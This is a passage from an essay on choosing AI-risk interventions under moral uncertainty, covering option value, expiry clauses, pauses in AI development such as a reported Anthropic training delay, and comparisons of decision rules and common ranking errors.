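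Suppose opponents of the project fund a study that always returns a "yes" if the definition is right and returns one 90% of the time if it is wrong. A "yes" should raise the adviser's credence only from 30% to 32%, so the study is worth nothing. An adviser who trusted it and switched to Open release after a "yes" would score 0.7 on average, compared with 2.8 without the study.

Factual research can also be selective. Plant reports Patrick Kaczmarek's suggestion that each delegate in a moral parliament would look for facts that persuade the others to support its preferred policies. For example, advocates of the extinction definition might fund work on how Deals with AIs could leave people with more power. The findings could be true and useful, but the adviser would also need to ask which studies nobody had a motive to fund.

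### When research takes time

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the value of information from what someone gives up to get it. They imagine Sophie, who could become a lawyer and greatly improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers' lives. She is 95% confident that helping her family is 100 times as important as helping strangers, and gives the remaining 5% to the view that the two are equally important. On these figures, she should be willing to spend about 16 of her 40 working years on getting a perfect answer. If a few years of study would teach her most of what she needs, she should stop then. Long study could also close off some careers and leave her without the later working years, when people often achieve most.

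Delay can also do harm in AI policy, because a catastrophe may happen before the research is finished or the options may become less effective. Suppose waiting shrinks every option's gains by the same proportion. In the running example, waiting for a perfect answer about the right definition is worthwhile if the gains shrink by less than 55%. For the study of the curtailed-potential definition, the limit is 43% if the study is 90% reliable and 24% if it is 75% reliable. At 60% reliability, no delay is worthwhile.

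## Keeping the choice reversible

An adviser who waits for better answers may lose part of what the options could achieve, but acting at once may lead to a mistake that nobody can correct. Economists studied the same dilemma in the 1970s, when they asked how governments should decide whether to build on natural land.

### Why an irreversible step needs a stronger case

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average and comparing the totals leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for people who are neutral about risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar case for delaying development.

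Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. A landowner can build now or wait, and anything built is permanent. The later benefits are uncertain, but the owner will learn what they are before the second decision. Let D be the later value of the land with buildings and N its later value without them. *Option value*, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open, is

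E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N])

where E means the average over what might happen. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning first and then picking the better use. The second is what the owner can expect by picking a use now, on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

Suppose the buildings would be worth 10 later, and the forest either 0 or 16 with equal probability. An owner who waits and learns the forest's value will build if it is worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 16, for an average of 13. Waiting therefore has an option value of 3, and building now makes sense only if it brings a benefit of more than 3 before the second decision. Comparing only the average values, 10 for the buildings and 8 for the forest, would favor building now for any interim benefit. If the owner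 has only a probability *q* of learning the forest's value, the benefit of building now must exceed 3*q*.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the owner learns something by waiting and can still act on it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that the 1974 result assumes the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. If people can learn only by building, the case for leaving the land alone is weaker.

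Inaction can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the money a policy costs and the benefits it gives up may both be impossible to recover. A government that builds data centres for an international AI project can't get all its money back if it changes its mind, but if it waits, another country may take the lead and the project may no longer be possible.

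### Waiting for the right definition

In the running example, whose numbers are all illustrative, the Central project is the step that people might be unable to undo. Suppose the adviser can wait. Every option then keeps a share δ of its gains, and there is a probability *q* that the adviser learns for certain which definition of catastrophe is right. Choosing the Central project now scores 2.8, and a perfect answer would add 3.4, so waiting is better when

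δ × (2.8 + 3.4q) > 2.8.

The second column of the table gives the lowest *q* that justifies waiting. The third column gives the same threshold for an adviser who can also choose the revised Central project, and uses 4.2 and 2.0 in place of 2.8 and 3.4.

| Share of gains kept (δ) | Original five options | With the revised project |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 9% | 23% |
| 80% | 21% | 53% |
| 70% | 35% | 90% |
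| 50% | 82% | Never worth waiting |
| 40% | Never worth waiting | Never worth waiting |

A good compromise makes waiting much harder to justify. If δ is 80%, the adviser needs about a one-in-five chance of a definitive answer to justify waiting when only the original options are available. Once the revised project is available, that chance must be better than even.

Delay may also damage some options more than others. The Central project, for example, depends on its lead and could lose all its value if the lead disappeared. Suppose that happens but the other options keep their full gains. An adviser who learned nothing would then choose Transparency work, which scores 1.6, and a perfect answer would raise the average to 3.8. Waiting would be worth 1.6 + 2.2*q*, so *q* would have to exceed 55% to justify it.

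Even 21% looks optimistic for a moral question that careful people have not settled. We seem more likely to learn within a few years whether outside checks can restrain a powerful AI project, which would help us estimate how likely a closed human regime is. An adviser who wants to wait should say what they expect to learn and by when.

### Starting with an expiry date

The adviser could instead start the project under a treaty that expires unless its members renew it. Under the curtailed-potential definition, in which the adviser has a credence of 0.3, the Central project loses 6 points. An expiry clause that undid this harm with probability *q* would raise the project's score by 0.3 × 6 × *q*, or 1.8*q*, to 2.8 + 1.8*q*.

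Starting the project now with the clause can be better than waiting because the project's benefits begin immediately. If δ is 80% and the clause works whenever people learn the right definition, waiting is better only when *q* is above 61%. If δ is 50%, starting with the clause is better however likely people are to learn the right definition.

The clause exists to undo the harm of a closed regime, but such a regime would try to stop the clause from working. Suppose the clause would work 90% of the time while the project's board still answers to the member governments, but only 10% of the time after a few people have taken control. The clause's value depends on the 10% figure, which makes it worth about 0.2 points instead of 1.6.

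Voting rules can help before anyone has taken control. Under Forethought's plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States holds 52%. If ending the project counted as a major decision, the United States could keep it going alone. If the project instead expired unless members renewed it by a two-thirds vote, the United States would need allies holding at least another 15% of the votes. Members would also need a practical way to enforce the expiry, such as control over computers on their own territory.

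An expiry clause could also end a project that was doing well. Under the extinction and disempowerment definitions, the Central project contributes 4.6 points to the score. If *f* is the probability that members wrongly let it lapse, the clause reduces the expected score by 4.6*f* points and is worthwhile only if *f* is below about 0.39*q*. At a *q* of 50%, *f* would have to be below about 20%.

MacAskill and Assadi propose measures of this kind in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They want major international laws and treaties, particularly those on the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space, to include explicit reauthorisation clauses. They also suggest a temporary ban on settling or acquiring territory beyond Earth, and international agreements or limits on computing power that would give people more time to deliberate before AGI arrives. They generally advise avoiding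 harmful lock-ins and improving any that do happen.

The ban on space settlement would probably sacrifice the least of these options. Bostrom (2003) compared the length of a delay with the length of the whole future. By that measure, a ten-year ban would waste one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. Delaying AGI could sacrifice far more, since it would affect medicine, national power and everything else that depends on AI.

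### Does extinction deserve special treatment?

Option value seems to provide a simple argument for preventing extinction first. If humanity survives, even in a bad state, later generations can keep asking which outcomes are worth avoiding and correct earlier mistakes. Even someone who thinks the curtailed-potential definition is more likely to be right might prioritize preventing extinction, because only extinction would make it impossible to find out which definition is correct.

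Bostrom made a related argument in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He wrote that people who are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Preserving that ability requires more than survival, because people under permanent AI rule might still recognise what is valuable but would be unable to steer towards it.

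The main objection follows from Fisher's two conditions. Survival preserves options only if later decision-makers can learn they were wrong and are free to change course. They must also want to. Under permanent AI rule, people could not change course, whatever they learned. The rulers of a closed human regime could change course but might not want to.

Such rulers, like the immortal dictator in *Beyond Existential Risk*, might avoid moral arguments altogether. They could also commit their resources to their original aims in advance, so that changing their minds later would make no difference. The option to change course would be most valuable in a badly governed world, but the rulers of that world would be the least likely to use it.

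The mathematics has the same weakness. Option value can't be negative in the land model because the person who chooses later has the same aims as the person who waits. Suppose instead that the landowner's heir will always pick the worse use. The land will be worth 0 or 10 later, an average of 5, so the owner would do better to build at once and get 10. Similarly, someone who expects a future of vast suffering would rather nobody had some of the options that survival leaves open.

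How much the argument for extinction adds therefore depends on how often survivors recover. The running example assumes that they never do, since both permanent AI rule and the closed human regime last for good. Suppose instead that some closed regimes fall and leave the future's potential intact. The Central project makes such regimes 16 points more likely, so its gain under the curtailed-potential definition becomes

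−6 + 16 × (share of closed regimes that fall).

The loss disappears if the share is above 37.5%. Suppose that to recover, people under such a regime would have to be free to end it, know enough to do so well, and be willing, and that each condition had a 70% chance of holding. If these chances were independent, the chance of recovery would be 34%, and the project would still do slight harm. A surveillance state could easily lower all three chances at once.

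An adviser should include these chances of recovery in the forecast and not count them again by giving extinction extra weight for being irreversible. The two outcomes still differ, because the chance of recovering from extinction is zero and the chance of recovering from a dictatorship is at least a little higher. This assumes that no capable successors remain after extinction. If AI systems killed everyone and carried on, they would still be making choices, though perhaps not ones that any human would endorse.

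### What a pause can and cannot give back

A pause in AI development is only partly reversible. A government can lift it at any time, but that doesn't restore everything people lost in the meantime. Whether those losses count depends on the definition of catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence measures the losses to people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In one of its models, the best time to wait before launch, in years, is

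t = (1/r) × log(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

where *p* is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
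|---:|---:|
| 2% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait achieves most of the benefit.

A similar calculation gives the launch time that maximizes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe during the pause, and *r* the yearly rate at which the launch risk falls. If a successful launch ends the danger, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h / (h + r). Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

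- Under the extinction definition, suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone. The best wait is about 38 years.
- Under the curtailed-potential definition, suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that an authoritarian state takes the lead and makes its rule permanent. The best wait is about 10 years.

The values of *h* are invented, but they show how the same pause can do little harm under one definition and a lot under another. If avoiding extinction is all that matters, people can mostly correct an unnecessary ten-year pause by resuming work. If the pause lets a dictatorship win the race, resuming work won't remove the dictatorship. At Bostrom's death rate, about 61% of the people alive at the start would be dead after 38 years.

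Bostrom describes how a short pause could also become a permanent ban. Whenever the launch date arrives, those in charge may think "not today" and set another. They are likely to be neither very old nor very sick, so they can wait, and by the time they can't, younger people may have replaced them. A permanent ban could be a catastrophe under the curtailed-potential definition if humanity needs advanced AI to achieve most of its potential, but it isn't one under the extinction definition.

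Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. The Central project would be both, and its monopoly would remove the rivals whose progress might force it to end a pause.

The type of pause therefore matters. When the leading developer uses part of its lead to work on safety, the pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and might exempt the military or make a coup easier. A worldwide ban leaves nowhere for development to continue, and Bostrom warns that the system needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. In that case, a ban meant to prevent extinction would itself curtail humanity's potential.

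Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have the system to study, so much of the useful information depends on having the system, whereas in the 1974 model information arrives with time alone.

This advice also replaces a fixed launch date with a policy that responds to evidence. In one version of the model, developers run a new safety test each time they have cut the risk by another 20%, and a system fails the test with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Under the best policy, developers launch early after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. But tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Survival under a bad regime would require the same of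 them.

Such tests during a late, short pause could greatly improve the adviser's forecasts and still do almost nothing to settle which definition is right.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. He explained, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026)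 reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its other research. The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimated postponement of 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, which thinks the figure is slightly too low.

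Restricting how companies use new models could have a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

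The six weeks may have improved safety by more than a 2 to 3 day delay in capabilities would on its own. If Anthropic's staff used the time to make theft harder, the risk could fall even if dangerous AI arrived on the same date. Amodei (2026) wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people must use the time they gain wisely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work.

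This kind of delay is easy to justify by the standards of the running example. If waiting reduced every option's gains by 1%, the adviser would need less than a 1% chance of learning the right definition to make waiting worthwhile. The delay is also easy to undo under all three definitions, since Anthropic can start training in January with most of its position intact. But six weeks is far too short to settle what counts as a catastrophe, so the delay's value has to come from the safety work.

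A longer pause would need powers that governments don't yet have. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society may need "the option to buy time". They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Building those tools has clear option value because it would make a pause more feasible without committing anyone to one. One risk is that someone later uses the same tools to control a rival or a population.

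Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, the United States would resume research, as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A unilateral pause that long would far outlast the American lead, and lifting the pause would not restore it.

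## Choosing between the rules and checking the ranking

Waiting can postpone a choice between interventions, and an expiry clause can make the choice easier to undo, but an adviser still has to put one option first. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the decision rules on the five original options of the running example. Where a rule uses credences, they are 0.4 for the extinction definition and 0.3 for each of the other two. If one credence changes, the other two keep their ratio. The last column gives one change that would put a different option first or leave the rule without a clear winner.

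| Rule | What it needs | First choice | A change that overturns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok with a low bar | A threshold for an acceptable outcome | Deals with AIs | Raising the bar above the value of permanent AI rule |
| Expected value of the futures | A value for each future | Transparency work | Valuing a closed human regime below 0.4 or above 0.56 |
| My Favourite Theory | Credences | Deals with AIs | Splitting the extinction definition into two versions |
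| Expected choiceworthiness | Credences, common scale | Central project | A credence above 39% in curtailed potential, or stakes over 1.5 times as high under it |
| Borda rule | Credences | Transparency work | A credence below 25% in curtailed potential |
| Parliament voting on pairs | Credences, order of votes | No stable winner | Changing the order of votes |
| Nash bargaining from no action | Credences, disagreement point | Transparency work (91%) | Finding that it makes extinction 1.5 points likelier than forecast |
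| Nash bargaining from each definition's worst option | Credences, disagreement point | Transparency work (54%) | A credence below 28% in curtailed potential |
| Minimax regret | Common scale | Transparency work | Adding the plan for one government to seize all advanced AI |
| Robust satisficing | A threshold for a good enough gain | Transparency work | Raising the threshold above about 1.6 points |
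| Domain criterion | A way to count sets of credences | Central project | Adding four near-copies of the Central project |

Transparency work comes first in six of the eleven rows, but that count is weak evidence for it. The Borda rule, bargaining, minimax regret and robust satisficing all tend to penalise an option that does badly under some definition, so their agreement is closer to one argument than to several. The example also assumes that Transparency work makes small gains under every definition, a pattern these rules reward.

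Supporters of a real disclosure law would have to show that it has those gains, with evidence that outsiders act on what developers disclose, that disclosure doesn't help careless competitors catch up, and that a government couldn't use the information to decide which laboratory to take over.

Improving an option can matter more than choosing a rule. If the adviser adds the revised Central project, which has strong outside checks, that project ranks first in seven of the eleven rows and ties with Transparency work under robust satisficing. Deals with AIs still ranks first under My Favourite Theory and maxipok, because each rule uses a single definition, and the pairwise votes still form a cycle.

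### How much the rule matters in practice

The choice of rule can matter as much with real causes as it does in the example. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the organisation's parliament tool to divide money between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Davis kept the moral views and the facts the same and changed only the rule for combining them. Depending on the rule, any of the three areas could get at least 75% of the money.

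Davis thinks the evidence for any one rule is weak. Philosophers mostly agree on each rule's strengths and faults but disagree about how much each fault matters. Sustained work on the subject also began only around 2000. Davis compares this to a field with ten theories of the origin of life, decades of disagreement and little prospect of decisive evidence. An outsider to such a field shouldn't assign much more than a 10% probability to any one theory.

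Choosing a rule still leaves other decisions. Approval voting needs a cut-off for what delegates will accept, and there is no natural value for it. Bargaining users must decide whether a theory that refuses every compromise is like a tough coalition partner or like a terrorist whom a real parliament would exclude. Davis concludes that people should be humble about which cause is best, but not that all choices are equally good. A charity that pursues the same goal as another but less efficiently is still a worse choice.

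Forecasts can affect the ranking as much as the choice of rule. Rethink Priorities found that increasing a project's assumed benefits could make Artists Without Borders, a fictional arts charity, rank first under almost every worldview in the tool. An adviser who spends far more time on the rule than on the forecasts is probably dividing the time badly.

### A rule for choosing rules

An adviser who is torn between expected choiceworthiness and minimax regret could look for a further rule to choose between them. They would probably be unsure about that rule too, and about the next one. Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, sets out the problem roughly as follows:

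1. A choice is rational only if some correct rule permits it and applies to the person choosing.
2. Suppose that rules apply only to people who accept them. Anyone with some credence in a rival rule that forbids the choice then needs a higher-level rule that permits it despite their doubt.
3. At every level, a reasonable person has some credence in a rule that forbids the choice.
4. No choice is therefore ever rational, even for someone with unlimited time to think.

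Tarsney finds this conclusion unacceptable and rejects the supposition in step 2. At least one rule must apply to people whether or not they accept it.

Tarsney's candidate is the *enkratic principle*, which holds that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. The working version for uncertain people is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The regress then stops at the first rule for handling moral doubt. Tarsney argues that following the right decision rule matters only because it generally helps people do what they have reason to do. An adviser should therefore take account of doubt about whether dictatorship is as bad as extinction, but may average over the definitions despite doubts about averaging.

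One objection is that someone who has heard excellent arguments against expected choiceworthiness would still have to follow it. Tarsney accepts this drawback, but argues that every account of rationality must set some standard that applies even to people who reject it. Tarsney also discusses the philosopher Andrew Sepielli's more modest view that acting always takes a leap of faith, but that the leap is less reckless when we are unsure about a higher-level rule than when we are unsure about an ordinary moral one.

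Doubt about the common scale can restart the regress. The adviser could assign credences to several exchange rates, but would still have to choose a unit in which to average them. Sometimes the doubt does not affect which project ranks first. For example, range, variance and best-to-zero scaling all put the Central project first.

Another possibility is that the levels eventually agree. Suppose the adviser is evenly split between expected choiceworthiness and a cautious rule that averages an option's expected score with its worst score. The Central project scores 2.8 under the first and −1.6 under the second. Applying the same two rules to those scores gives 0.6 and −0.5, and applying them again gives 0.05 and about −0.23. The gap between the two scores shrinks by three-quarters at each level, and they settle at about −0.13. The scores for Transparency work settle at 1.4, so it ranks first.

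Tarsney describes a proof that scores always settle if there are finitely many rules at each level and each rule gives every option a number strictly between the lowest and highest from the level below. Many well-known rules don't meet these conditions. My Favourite Theory, for example, copies one theory's score. If the adviser had, at every level, 1% credence in judging options by their worst score and 99% in expected choiceworthiness, the Central project's score would sink to −6. Tarsney therefore doubts that this is a general solution.

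An adviser can look for an option that several different rules support. In *AMA*, an online question session with Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues about their work on Rethink Priorities' tools, one of them wants "an overlapping consensus of reasons" before any important decision. The revised Central project has something like this support, since it does well on average and avoids a large regret. But the rules don't always agree, and a person can manufacture agreement by consulting only similar ones.

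The adviser can also match the rule to the kind of uncertainty, for example by averaging over one person's moral doubts but bargaining between people who hold different definitions. In another paper, Clatterbuck and colleagues say that the choice of method depends on what kind of community people want to be and which democratic ideals should govern their decisions. Someone could doubt the matching rule too, so it doesn't refute the regress argument, but a minister can explain it in public.

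A common scale is worth using when one is available. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the favourite-theory rule, which he earlier defended, can recommend a series of choices that every theory the person believes in rates worse than the opposite series. Suppose an adviser favours the extinction definition this year and the disempowerment definition next year. This year's choice gains 1 point under the extinction definition and loses 10 under the disempowerment definition, and next year's does the reverse. Together they lose 9 points under each definition. Gustafsson finds the same problem in other rules that avoid comparing stakes, including the Borda rule and variance scaling.

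### Errors that spoil a ranking

**Counting extinction more than once.** All three definitions in the example count extinction as a catastrophe, so their risks overlap. With no action, the risks are 10%, 30% and 40%. The chance of any of the three bad futures is 40%, not the 80% you get by adding them. Likewise, the Central project's gains of 4 and 10 points under the first two definitions don't make a total gain of 14 points, because the 10 already includes the 4. Averaging with credences that add up to 1 avoids this double counting.

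The list can also include the same definition twice, with different stakes. Davis imagines someone with a 10% credence in contractualism, which judges actions by principles that people could reasonably accept. If that person also has a 0.1% credence in a version with stakes 100,000 times as high, that version gets 1,000 times the weight of the original in an expected-choiceworthiness calculation.

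One sign that someone set the inputs after seeing the results is a credence just on the convenient side of a break-even point, such as 38% when the winner changes at 39%. Another is a set of doubtful judgements that all favour the same project. Rethink Priorities says it chose the default sizes of its fictional projects partly because they gave intuitive rankings, which is reasonable in a teaching tool. Changing inputs after an absurd result can also be reasonable, because the result can expose a real mistake. But the ranking is then not independent evidence for the intuitions that helped to produce it.

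Publishing the inputs lets other people check them. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a model with 14 worldviews to divide donations between causes, and it publishes the model's default inputs. A commenter asked whether the model was very sensitive to giving effects more than 500 years away some weight instead of none. The team confirmed that it can be very sensitive to this choice, though using several worldviews reduces the effect.

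Leaving out options can change the results. When Davis added one project on pest management to a list of nine, the Borda rule's allocation changed substantially and those of most other rules changed slightly. A ranking is suspect if it compares a favoured project only with doing nothing, or if nobody has tried to fix the runner-up's main fault. Leaving out moral views causes similar problems. Another commenter on the fund pointed out that its quiz for donors had no answer between animals not mattering and a shrimp's welfare counting for 0.1% as much as a human's. Rethink Priorities replied that it had simplified the quiz and that an advanced mode allows other values.

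Separate teams scoring an intervention under different definitions may use different forecasts. In the running example, an adviser can detect this by checking what the gains imply about the probability of each future. If a report gave the Central project gains of 4, 10 and 25 points, the difference between the last two would imply a 15-point fall in the probability of a closed human regime. That probability starts at only 10%, so at least one team must have used a different forecast.

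**Believing the winner's score.** The highest estimate is often too high, a problem known as the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose four options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest will be about 2.1 points too high on average. With ten options, it will be about 3.1 points too high.

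The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for similar interventions, and to move the least certain estimates furthest:

adjusted score = m + V / (V + E) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true score of similar interventions, V is the variance of their true scores and E is the square of the estimate's standard error. If m and V are both 1, the Central project's expected choiceworthiness falls from 2.8 (standard error 2) to 1.36. Transparency work's falls only from 1.6 (standard error 0.5) to 1.48, which puts it first. The correction depends on m and V, which are hard to estimate for interventions that nobody has tried. But if the top option also has the least certain score, its lead may not be real.

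### A checklist for someone else's ranking

- Do each option's probability changes add up to zero, and does every definition use the same ones?
- Does each bad future count only once, and do the credences add up to 1?
- Did the adviser write down the credences, exchange rate and thresholds before seeing the results?
- How far is each of those inputs from the value at which the winner changes?
- Does the list include improved versions of the losing options, and does the winner depend on a proposal that nobody would carry out?
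- Why does this rule suit this decision, and which option would win under a very different rule?
- Has someone with no stake in the winner estimated its effects separately?
- If the winner supposedly helps under every definition, what is the evidence for each gain, and are the gains large enough to matter?
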